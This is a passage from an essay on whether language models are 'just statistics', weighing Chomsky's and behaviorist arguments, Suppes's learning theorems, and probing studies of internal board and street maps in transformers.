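The argument works against a table with a separate entry for each context, but not against a system, such as a language model, that calculates the probabilities for many contexts from the same smaller set of numbers. Adjusting a weight after one sentence changes the model's predictions in countless contexts it has not been trained on. The number of possible contexts doesn't determine whether those changes are improvements.

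### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky made this sentence famous in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), using it to show that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. He also used it to argue against statistical models of grammar. Presumably, neither the sentence nor the same words in reverse order, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. Any statistical model would therefore rule out both as equally remote from English, he argued, even though English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical.

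This inference holds for a model that only counts. If "green ideas" and "ideas green" never occur in the training text, both have a count of zero. In *Formal Grammar and Information Theory: Together Again?* (2000), the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tried a model that does more. It is still a bigram model, but it goes from one word to the next by way of 16 hidden classes:

$$P(w' \mid w) = \sum_{c=1}^{16} P(c \mid w)\, P(w' \mid c).$$

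Here $w$ is the current word, $w'$ the next one and $c$ a class. The program learns the classes by adjusting both sets of probabilities until they make a large body of newspaper text as probable as possible. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar class probabilities.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that "green" leads to a class made up mostly of plural nouns with probability 0.6, and that "ideas" has a share of 0.001 in that class. Then "green ideas" gets a probability of at least 0.0006, even if the pair never occurred. Suppose also that "ideas" leads to a class of adjectives with probability only 0.02, and that "green" has a share of 0.001 there. If no other class contributes much, "ideas green" gets about 0.00002, which is about 30 times less.

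Pereira's trained model made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order, an average factor of about 21 for each of the four word pairs. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, such a model needs about 1.6 million probabilities, while a full table of word pairs needs 2.5 billion.

So Chomsky was wrong that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. Pereira's model is still a poor grammar of English, because it predicts each word from only the previous one. The argument from nesting therefore applies to it, and it can't make "are" agree with a distant "people". A high probability also doesn't mean that a string is grammatical, since a short, garbled string of common words may well be more probable than a long, correct sentence full of rare ones.

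### Associations among things nobody says

In 1968 Thomas Bever, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett claimed to have found a formal limitation of associationism in general. They took associationists to be committed to the rule that associations can hold only between items in the vocabulary that describes the behavior itself, such as stimuli, responses or words.

Their counterexample was the language of mirror images, which Chomsky had also used in 1956. It contains strings such as "aa", "abba" and "baab", and four rules produce all of them:

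$$S \to aSa, \qquad S \to bSb, \qquad S \to aa, \qquad S \to bb.$$

The derivation of "abba" starts with $S$, which becomes $aSa$, and then the remaining $S$ becomes $bb$. $S$ is a placeholder for a mirror-image string and never appears in a finished string.

Associations between neighboring letters don't help with this language, since either letter may follow either letter. Associations between matching letters (the first with the last, the second with the second-last) look more promising, but which letters match depends on where the middle is, and nothing in the string marks the middle. *TNP 7. Associationism*, on Stephen's Web, reports their argument that we can recognize a string as well formed only with respect to a set of rules. If so, someone who has learned the language must know something equivalent to $S$, which associations that only connect letters to letters do not include.

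This argument is sound against mechanisms that contain only links between observable items. Hull had already gone beyond such links when he posited unobserved stimuli and responses inside the animal. Pereira's hidden classes also go beyond them, because the classes cannot be observed in newspaper text.

Bever, Fodor and Garrett's argument also applies only to the learned mechanism, not to the learning rule, although behaviorists tended to want both to be associative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* illustrates the difference with a child whose father always cooks as soon as he gets home. The child might form a bare link, so that the father's arrival brings dinner to mind, or might learn that *if* he is home, dinner will come soon. The same kind of learning could produce either result, but the second has a structure that a bare link lacks.

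### Suppes's trained automata

The most technical defense of stimulus-response theory came from Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who also ran learning experiments. He complained that linguists had declared, without a theorem or data, that conditioning could not explain language learning even in principle. In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, Suppes (1969) proved a theorem about finite automata, which are devices with a finite number of states that read symbols and change state according to a table. For any such automaton whose states can all be reached from the starting one, there is a stimulus-response model that, given enough training, comes to match it exactly.

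His main idea was to treat the learner's previous response as part of the present stimulus. He imagined a rat in a maze with a black or white card at each choice point, rewarded as follows:

| Previous turn | Card | Rewarded turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

A black card means "turn the same way as before" and a white card means "switch", so the rat needs both the card and its previous turn to choose a direction. A rat that has learned the four combinations of card and previous turn can run a maze of any length, including lengths it has never tried. Its latest turn shows whether it has passed an odd or an even number of white cards. Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether rats would learn this. Two pigeons learned such a schedule, with an external signal to remind them of their last response, and erred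 well under 1 percent of the time.

Column addition works the same way. A pupil has to remember only whether to carry a one from one column to the next, so two states are enough. To add 47 and 15, the pupil meets 7 and 5 with nothing carried, writes 2 and carries one, then meets 4 and 1 with one carried and writes 6. There are 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so a pupil who learns all 200 combinations can add numbers of any length.

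This is novel behavior, and it comes from stimulus-response links. Calling the carry a response does not stretch the term much, since Suppes notes that most teachers have beginners say it aloud. Stimulus-response theories therefore do not always fail on untrained cases. Suppes's learner can handle new sequences of trained combinations, but when it meets an untrained combination, his axioms have it guess with a fixed probability.

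Critics pointed out that a finite automaton can't recognize the mirror-image language, so the theorem doesn't cover Chomsky's main example. Suppes acknowledged this restriction and promised a sequel on richer grammars.

Another difficulty is that the trainer in the 1969 theorem must indicate the right response after every step, which requires already knowing the automaton's table and being able to see which state the learner is in. Parents don't correct children this way. Suppes (1975), in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, called this the central limitation of his theorem. He and his student William Rottmayer had by then worked out a version in which the learner hears only "correct" or "incorrect" at the end of a whole sequence. In this version, the steps in between become responses that nobody can observe, and the learner ends up classifying things as the automaton would, without necessarily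 having the same states.

Suppes acknowledged that whether one calls these hidden steps responses or internal states is a matter of terminology. "Response" had meant something an observer could record, and calling the hidden steps responses stretches the word to cover what Chomsky's side had said was missing.

Michael Arbib, a computer scientist, objected that the learning would take too long. A plan with eight components, each with four states, has $4^8$, or 65,536, states, and Suppes's learner needs separate training for each combination of state and stimulus. With 50,000 words as stimuli, there are about 3.3 billion combinations.

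Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, answered that such estimates are usually guesses and usually too high. Addition had turned out to need only two states. He pointed out that anyone can flip a coin 100 times, although there are $2^{100}$ possible outcomes, and that a real learner would likewise pass through only a tiny share of the possible states. This is a fair answer about training time, but it explains less about the newspaper reader, who meets combinations that never came up in training, where Suppes's learner could only guess.

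In the same reply he dismissed Bever, Fodor and Garrett's proof as "a melange of confusions from end to end", without saying what the confusions were. But he accepted that the number of states was a fundamental problem and that stimulus-response theorists still had to show in detail how substantial learning takes place.

Suppes later extended the theory beyond finite automata. In *Current Directions in Mathematical Learning Theory*, he describes a theorem by which a learner of this general type can eventually acquire any computable function. This answers the objection that such models can't learn the mirror-image language. But if a stimulus-response model can learn to do anything a computer can, then no computable behavior, once learned, counts against the theory. Only facts about the learning could, such as how fast it happens and what errors the learner makes along the way.

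### Predicting the next word with a grammar

None of these results rules out every system that learns probabilities from strings. For example, a probabilistic grammar can give each of the four mirror-image rules a probability of 1/4. The string "abba" then has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

Suppose someone has seen only "ab" and wants to predict the next letter. The string must have an outer pair of a's around an inner string that starts with b. That inner string is equally likely to be "bb" or something longer. If it is "bb", the next letter is b. If it is longer, the next letter is equally likely to be a or b. The nested grammar therefore gives ordinary next-letter probabilities, 3/4 for b and 1/4 for a.

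This works in general, because the probability of any string is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

One can restate any process that generates strings as a series of next-word predictions. "It predicts the next word from learned probabilities" therefore describes a system's output but leaves open the mechanism, which could be a table, a set of hidden classes or a grammar. Next-word prediction is compatible with having a grammar, but that doesn't show that training on text will produce one.

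Any actual transformer has a limited context window and stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has only finitely many possible states. Strictly speaking, it is a finite-state device, and by Chomsky's 1956 argument it cannot handle unlimited nesting, which is also true of every laptop. The limit has no practical effect, because with a window of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible contexts has about 470,000 digits.

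Theorists get more informative results by asking what an idealized transformer with a fixed set of weights can do on strings of any length. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn studied tasks where changing a single symbol changes the answer, such as telling whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones, which is what the two-state maze requires with white cards. He proved, under certain assumptions about the network, that each symbol affects the output less as the string grows, so the transformer's confidence falls toward chance. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer by hand that always gets the answer right, and showed that a standard rescaling step restores its confidence.

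Transformers handle nested brackets well as long as the depth is limited. Shunyu Yao and colleagues proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) that a small network can do this with very little memory for each token. So the Chomsky hierarchy of grammars is a poor guide to what is hard for transformers. A task that needs only two states can give them trouble, while nesting to a fixed depth is comparatively easy, even though it takes a finite automaton a great many states.

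However, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps before it answers can recognize any language that a finite automaton can, using about as many steps as there are symbols in the input. It can write down the automaton's current state, then read that back together with the next symbol, the same pair that Suppes's pigeons learned to respond to.

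## What "just statistics" can mean, and whether Chomsky's dilemma applies

These very different mechanisms can all predict the next word, so calling a language model "just statistics" doesn't tell us which kind it has. People use the phrase to make at least four claims. Two are true or nearly true but rule out nothing interesting. The other two would rule out a lot, but evidence could refute them.

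### The stochastic parrot

The best-known slogan of this kind, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In the slides for a later talk, Bender (2022) called it a survey and position paper, with no new experiments or data analysis. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that it broadly criticized the scale of the models, the sources of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique.

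That part did include an argument about what models contain. In the passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, Bender and her co-authors deny that a model's text rests on an intention to communicate, or on any representation of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Their reason is that nothing in the training involved telling a listener one's thoughts. That reason is about training, but the conclusion is about the trained network, so researchers can test the conclusion by looking for a representation of the world inside the network.

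Bender has not softened her view. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that language models only manipulate form and imitate how people use language in many contexts. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that readers imagine a mind behind the text because they are used to human writers, and that no such mind exists. Mitchell seems less attached to the "stochastic parrot" slogan. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the 2021 passage, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and links to updates that Bender and Mitchell each published this year. Mitchell's is titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*.

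### Four claims behind one phrase

| Claim | What would refute it | Does it compete with an explanation by rules, maps or reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: the model repeats or splices stored text | Correct output that shares no long stretch with the training text | Yes |
| Surface statistics: its output follows from the frequencies of words and short sequences | Correct output where those frequencies are equal or favor a wrong answer | Yes |
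| Training: developers only fitted its probabilities to text | A record of some other kind of training | No |
| Probability: it computes nothing but the probability of each next token given the context | No output could | No |

The copying claim is sometimes true, since models do reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word. Lin thinks we can settle it by checking whether each output is a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of something in the training set. Every English sentence is a splice if the pieces can be single words, so anyone who claims that models splice their training text has to set a minimum length for the pieces before checking. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a separate program scores them, was tested on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on several, and the improved solutions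 can't be copies. Lin credits the novelty to the search and the scoring as well as the model, so the result does not show what the model could do alone.

*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) describes a standard test of the surface-statistics claim. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A model that uses only the last three words can't do this reliably, because "keys" is four words back and the experimenter can always add more words in between. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the right verb the higher probability in every sentence with a plural subject and in 79 percent of those with a singular one. People produce the right form about 85 percent of the time.

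The test compares two verbs in the same sentence because raw sentence probabilities are misleading. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", only because the second sentence has rarer words. If short-range frequencies explained GPT-2's verb choices, there would be no reason to think it keeps track of the subject, so that explanation does compete with one based on rules.

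The training claim is true of a model fresh from pretraining but false of the chatbots people use, which developers also train on preferences and rewards. Grzankowski, with Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber, compares these chatbots to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer adjusted it for children who were playing with it. On their view, WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose.

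Even where the training claim is true, it is compatible with an explanation by reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task and predicting the end of a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. A network trained on such examples might or might not learn arithmetic, and the training objective is the same either way.

The probability claim is close to a definition, and Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) treats it as the strict meaning of "language model". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber had cited an earlier paper of his as a clear statement of the view that models are "just" next-token predictors. Shanahan replied that he never meant "just" to imply so much, and that he should have written that intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it.

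In Chomsky's notation, the probability claim is $R = f(S, H)$, where $S$ is the context and $H$ is the training, so it only states the problem. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber show how little it explains by comparing a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction doesn't explain why only one can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s.

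### Skinner's terms in a language model

Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms applied to almost no speech in their laboratory sense and to anything in a looser sense. Much of this dilemma does not apply to language models, because each of Skinner's terms has an exact counterpart in them.

| Skinner's term | Counterpart | What an investigator can record |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | The context | The full list of tokens, before the model responds |
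| Response | The next token | One item from a fixed vocabulary |
| Response strength | The token's probability | A number for every token in the vocabulary, including those the model doesn't produce |
| Reinforcement | A weight update | The change in every weight |

Skinner could not say what controlled the response "Dutch" until he heard it. To find out what led a language model to a word, an investigator can delete part of the context, run the model again and see how the word's probability changes. The probability also serves as a measure of response strength, so nobody has to judge strength from loudness or speed.

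The law of effect also stops being a tautology. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a small model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and "Lyon" 0.8. A network computes these probabilities by giving each token a score, raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by their total. When the training text continues with "Paris", the pretraining rule raises the score for "Paris" by the step size times $1 - 0.2$ and lowers the score for "Lyon" by the step size times 0.8. If the step size is 1 and the program can adjust the scores directly, the probability of "Paris" rises to about 0.55 after one update and about 0.75 after a second.

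We can calculate a training update without watching what the model does next. In a real network, the update changes weights that many contexts share, so training on one sentence can make the model worse at another, and too large a step can even lower the probability it was supposed to raise. The claim that an update strengthens a response could therefore be false, whereas Skinner's version could not, because he identified reinforcers by their effects.

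Some of behaviorism's difficulties remain. The context may be a thousand words long, and even a complete record of it doesn't show which features affected the output. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, but people usually care about answers, and a model answering yes to a question may spread its probability over "yes", "correct" and "that's right". Skinner's operant was a class of responses, and someone still has to decide which wordings belong to the same class.

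Lin adds that we should distinguish the distribution a model has learned from the samples a product draws from it. Many products use a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the program picks a token. With two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.69 and 0.31. We can state response strength exactly only once we know such settings.

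### "Similar to the training data"

People who say that a model is only matching patterns usually mean that a whole answer, not a single token, resembles something in the training text. The problem with "Dutch" can arise again with this claim.

Roitblat asked ChatGPT which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead. It answered that they weigh the same, although a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. He then searched Google for versions of the riddle. The familiar one, with a pound of each, had 4,750 results in one order and 1,240 in the other. The version with a kilogram of each had seven. His own question had one, posted long after ChatGPT was trained. He concluded that his question's similarity to the familiar riddle, not the meaning of its words, had controlled the answer.

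He may well be right about this answer. The counts are real, even if Google results are only a rough guide to what ChatGPT was trained on, and the familiar riddle explains why the model made this mistake. But he looked for similar text after he saw the output. If ChatGPT had answered correctly, he could have cited the many pages that convert kilograms to pounds. An explanation that could account for either answer is empty, for the same reason as Skinner's account of the painting.

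A comment under Roitblat's essay on language models and behaviorism shows how easily this happens. The commenter had asked Google's Gemini Flash whether the name "Blood Moon" would still make sense if blood were blue and the physics of scattered light were different. The commenter judged the long answer correct and was impressed, but wondered whether someone had written the question and answer for the model's training. No correct answer could rule that out unless someone can search the training text.

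The remedy is to say beforehand what effect the similarity should have. A theorist could take well-known riddles, change a detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and predict that the model will still give it. Grzankowski and colleagues describe such a case, based on an old riddle in which a father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the altered riddle said that the mother had died or stressed that the surgeon was a man. This is good evidence for a learned association here, because a model that worked through the altered riddle would have answered differently.

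They also note that people make mistakes of this kind. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that they can't reason, so explaining one answer by an association does not show that a system relies only on associations.

Researchers must also decide how different a question has to be before it counts as new. Inventing a new scenario changes a story more than changing the names does, but Grzankowski and colleagues call the threshold a "murky theoretical question". Guttman and Kalish could rank their lights by wavelength before they tested the pigeons. Researchers can similarly measure how much each question overlaps with the training text before they ask it, if they use open models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose training text is public. Most companies keep their data secret, so researchers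 often can't check the claim that an answer from one of their models "must have been in the training data".

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised researchers who had named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034, and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, use this advice against words such as "reasoning". It works equally well against "pattern matching", which explains an answer only if the theorist can predict what the process would do with the next question.

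### Roitblat on who has to prove what

Because Roitblat sees language models as stimulus-response machines, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who attributes cognition to them. Psychologists who studied animals could see the behavior but not the mechanism, so they asked whether cognitive processes were *necessary* to explain it. With language models, he argues, we know the mechanism because engineers built it. It links contexts to tokens and adjusts the links to improve its guesses. He considers this sufficient to produce the text, so he asks whether adding cognition is *justified*, and thinks it would take "extraordinary evidence".

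High test scores would not be such evidence, because a model may pass a reasoning test without reasoning. Roitblat imagines two lawyers with the same result on the bar exam, one of whom studied law while the other memorized the answers.

Roitblat also finds much talk about machine reasoning circular, drawing on a distinction that MacCorquodale and Meehl made in 1948. Electrical resistance is the ratio of voltage to current, so it summarizes a voltage drop and can't explain it. Electrons can explain it because they are something other than the measurement. If "reasoning" means only a good score on reasoning tests, then it summarizes the score and can't explain it. Chomsky made a very similar complaint about reinforcement, and Roitblat is right to apply it to people who credit models with reasoning because of a benchmark score.

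His other argument is about meaning. Someone who knew only two sentences, identical except that a team that struggled for three quarters "had won" in one and "had lost" in the other, would have to conclude that "won" and "lost" mean nearly the same. He accepts that more text helps, but he thinks the problem is general. If meaning were only a matter of which words occur together, no fluent output could count as false, yet people notice when models are wrong. He thinks machines need concepts that work like small theories of the world to understand, and that they could have these without a biological brain.

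Some of Roitblat's premises are wrong, though. He writes that a model has to learn each association between a context and a token independently, and that the only information it stores about a token is its probability. Neither is true even of Pereira's small model, whose hidden classes let it rank word pairs it has never seen. A transformer represents each token by a long list of numbers and uses the same weights for every context. Roitblat also says that compression allows some generalization to similar contexts, which could not happen if the model learned each association separately.

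### What the engineers built and what the network learned

Engineers know a model's architecture and training objective because they wrote the code for both, but the weights come from training. Millière and Buckner, in their earlier *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), argue that architecture, objective, size and training data are often not enough to determine what a model can do, and that much depends on the mechanisms it acquires in training. On this view, Roitblat has shown that the learning rule is associative, but what mechanism the model has learned is still an open question.

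Networks trained on the same sentences can learn different rules. To turn "The dog that can bark is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the verb of the main clause to the front: "Is the dog that can bark hungry?" A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb would say "Can the dog that bark is hungry?" In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained to make questions learned the rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different and more realistic objective, and their models learned the rule based on clauses. Both kinds of network learned from strings of words, so knowing that a network was trained this way isn't enough to tell us which rule it will learn, though a skeptic can take the earlier result as a warning that networks settle for shortcuts.

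Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reported both studies in a reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier article. They blame many of the objections on an argument they call the "String Statistics Strawman":

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models (word chains of the kind Chomsky criticized), are statistical models trained on surface strings.
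3. Since Chomsky's work of 1957, linguists have known that surface string statistics cannot characterize such a system.
4. Therefore, language models do not model language in this sense.

Futrell and Mahowald deny that the conclusion follows from the second and third steps, because a system trained on strings may learn to represent more than strings. Children learn to speak from sounds, but we don't conclude that they can represent only sounds. The argument moves from the training claim in its premises to the surface-statistics claim in its conclusion.

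Bolhuis and colleagues, who commented on the earlier article, come close to making this argument. They call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyze strings of words, whereas the human mind recursively builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that training could be probabilistic and require that much data while the trained model still builds hierarchical structures, since a probabilistic grammar assigns probabilities to hierarchical structures.

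Murphy and colleagues rely more on tests. In one, they told models that "glart" is a word for a group of aliens and also for the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure of the answer. They tried the prompt on recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude and thought the answers were excellent, though they admit they picked an unusually fanciful example and that single prompts are a poor way to evaluate a model.

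Other commentators don't fit the label "strawman". Philip Resnik accepts that models and people may behave alike but doubts that they do so by similar means. He asks us to imagine aliens who learned to write by reading everything humans have ever written, and sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. This is a good argument against using models to explain people. But it leaves open how the aliens' brains work, so it doesn't support the claim that a model relies on surface statistics.

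Futrell and Mahowald sometimes make their case too easily, as when they write that it is hard to have long conversations with the latest models and still maintain that the models do not understand language at all. Roitblat's cookie jar is a fair reply to that. Futrell and Mahowald have better evidence from experiments in which researchers change something inside a network and check whether its output changes as a grammatical rule would predict. They warn, however, that even in these experiments an overly flexible method of analysis can find structure that is not in the network.

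Some linguists raise a different worry, that neural networks could learn to approximate anything. Ptolemy's astronomy put the earth at the center and added small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. Enough epicycles can fit any path, so a good fit is no evidence of how planets really move. Suppes's later theory has the same problem, because its learner could eventually acquire any computable function.

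Futrell and Mahowald answer that what matters is how easily a network learns one thing compared with another. They cite a study, co-written by Mahowald, that trained models on versions of English altered to follow rules that no human language is thought to have. Every altered version was harder for the models to learn than English. A learner that could learn anything equally well would not have shown this difference, although the finding doesn't prove that models share all the biases of human learners.

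### When a debunking explanation competes

Critics often offer facts about training or matrix multiplication as a reason to stop describing language models as reasoning or having beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for this to work. Accepting the debunking explanation must mean giving up the mental one, and the debunking explanation must be the better of the two.

Many debunking explanations fail the first condition. Most people don't think that explaining why someone reached for a glass in terms of neurons shows that the person wasn't thirsty. A critic who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning has to explain why neurons don't rule it out in people. Other explanations do compete with a mental explanation. If a model writes that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text plausibly explain the sentence fully, so the sentence is little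 evidence that the model feels anything.

On the second condition, critics usually appeal to parsimony, since explaining a model's behavior by next-token prediction assumes less than attributing a mind to it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony favors an explanation only when other things are equal, and here they are not. "It was trained to predict the next token" fits a model that passes a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs and one that fails, so people offer it after the fact, and it predicts neither result. The hypothesis that the model can work out what others believe predicts that it will also pass different tests of the same ability. The hypothesis that it has matched a familiar story predicts that small changes to the story will cause errors. These two hypotheses compete, and the training objective is compatible with both.

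But claims about a model's abilities can become empty too. When a model fails a test, a defender can say that it has the competence but something interfered with its performance. This is sometimes true, but if the defender says it after every failure, no result can count against the ability. The defense can be tested when it names a specific cause. For example, a defender might say that a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it receives tokens rather than letters. An experimenter can check this by spelling the word out with spaces between the letters. If the model still miscounts, tokenization no longer excuses the failure.

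## Tests for internal maps in language models

Tolman asked whether his rats behaved correctly when the route was new or the old one no longer worked, and whether anything inside them represented the layout. We can ask the same questions about a language model. Tolman had to infer an internal map from behavior, but researchers can record every number in a neural network while it runs, and change any of them.

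The most detailed results come from small transformers trained from scratch on a miniature world, such as a board game or a street map. Like language models, they are trained to predict the next token, and the researchers know the world's true layout exactly. But these results may not hold for a large model trained on ordinary text.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the current color of each disc, which may have changed several times.

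In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, such as "E3". The input did not include the board or state which squares were next to each other, such as C4 and C5. In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network.

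Copying does not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was only 0.02 percent. The four openings are equivalent by symmetry, but a network could exploit this only if it already represented something about the shape of the board.

### How a probe and an intervention work

For each move it reads, each layer of the network produces a list of 512 numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program that guesses some fact, such as what is on square E6, from the activations alone. Researchers build one in four steps:

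1. They run the network on many games and save its activations after each move.
2. They work out the true board after each move with an ordinary program.
3. They train the probe to predict the board from the activations, using part of this data.
4. They test the probe on the rest.

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply the activations $h$ by a table of weights $W$ to get one score per answer, then turn the scores into probabilities as a language model does. Suppose there were only two activations instead of 512, and the probe had learned the directions $(1, 0)$ for "mine" on E6, $(-1, 0)$ for "yours" and $(0, 1)$ for "empty". If the activations are $(-2, 0.5)$, the scores are $-2$, $2$ and $0.5$, and the probe gives "yours" a probability of about 0.81.

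Li and colleagues used linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and these were wrong about more than 20 percent of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7 percent. The same probe was wrong about 26 percent on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probe alone.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could identify the state of each Othello square with 99.6 percent accuracy when it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was. Tests that use only the categories a person would choose may therefore miss a map that the model has.

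An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see whether the network's output changes accordingly. In the two-number example, adding $4 \times (1, 0)$ turns $(-2, 0.5)$ into $(2, 0.5)$, and the probe now gives "mine" a probability of 0.81. The general form is

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

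where $d$ is the direction for the new state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The remaining layers then continue from the altered numbers. Researchers usually repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers can partly restore the original board from the record of moves.

If the network uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board, even though the record of moves hasn't changed. Li and colleagues tried this in 1,000 positions, using small repeated adjustments instead of a single addition. The edit reduced the average difference between the network's predictions and the legal moves on the altered board from 2.68 moves to 0.12. The average was 0.06 on altered boards that no legal game could reach, so the network was not recalling similar positions from its training. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 when they changed a disc's color by simple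 addition, and 0.02 when they removed a disc.

Tolman could block a path or turn the table around, but every such change also altered what the rat saw, so his critics could look for a cue such as the light. He could not change only where a rat took the food to be. Probes also help with the problem that "map" fitted whatever a rat did, because researchers can read the network's internal board before it moves and predict which moves should follow. Changing one square of that board alters the legality of several moves at once, and the network's predictions change together, as Sober expected if a single variable stood between stimulus and response.

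### Bags of heuristics

Othello networks also provide evidence for an associative reading. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 studies by jylin04 and colleagues and by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that transformers trained on Othello and on mathematical tasks compute with "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the world. A heuristic here is a rule that works in a limited range of cases. An invented example for Othello is "if D3 has been played and C3 has not, raise the score for C3". A network with thousands of these rules would resemble the town resident with her list of turns.

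But a bag of rules can also produce an internal board, just as the resident could end up with a map by learning her 85 links one at a time, from a separate experience of each street. The finding is therefore compatible with an internal board if the rules compute the board from the moves and later layers use the result, as the interventions suggest. It would be evidence against one if the rules predicted the next move directly from past moves.

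Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network sometimes bypasses its internal board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Yet editing the internal board still worked in these positions, reducing the average error from 1.99 moves to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have both a board and some shortcuts around it, much as Packard and McGaugh's rats had learned both where the food was and which way to turn.

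Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that these models also recover the layout of the board, with up to 99 percent accuracy. This extends the finding to the designs of general-purpose models, but the seven models learned the game by training on it.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

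In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to Tolman's mazes. They wrote journeys through Manhattan as text, giving each an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "NE". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes from maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

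The network trained on shortest routes gave a valid route for 99 percent of the origin and destination pairs that were not in training, and the shortest route for 97 percent. Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there.

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours (%) | 1% chance of detour per turn (%) | 10% chance (%) | 75% chance (%) |
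|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about 30 percent of 35-turn trips would include at least one. If the routes were roughly that long, almost every trip with a detour failed.

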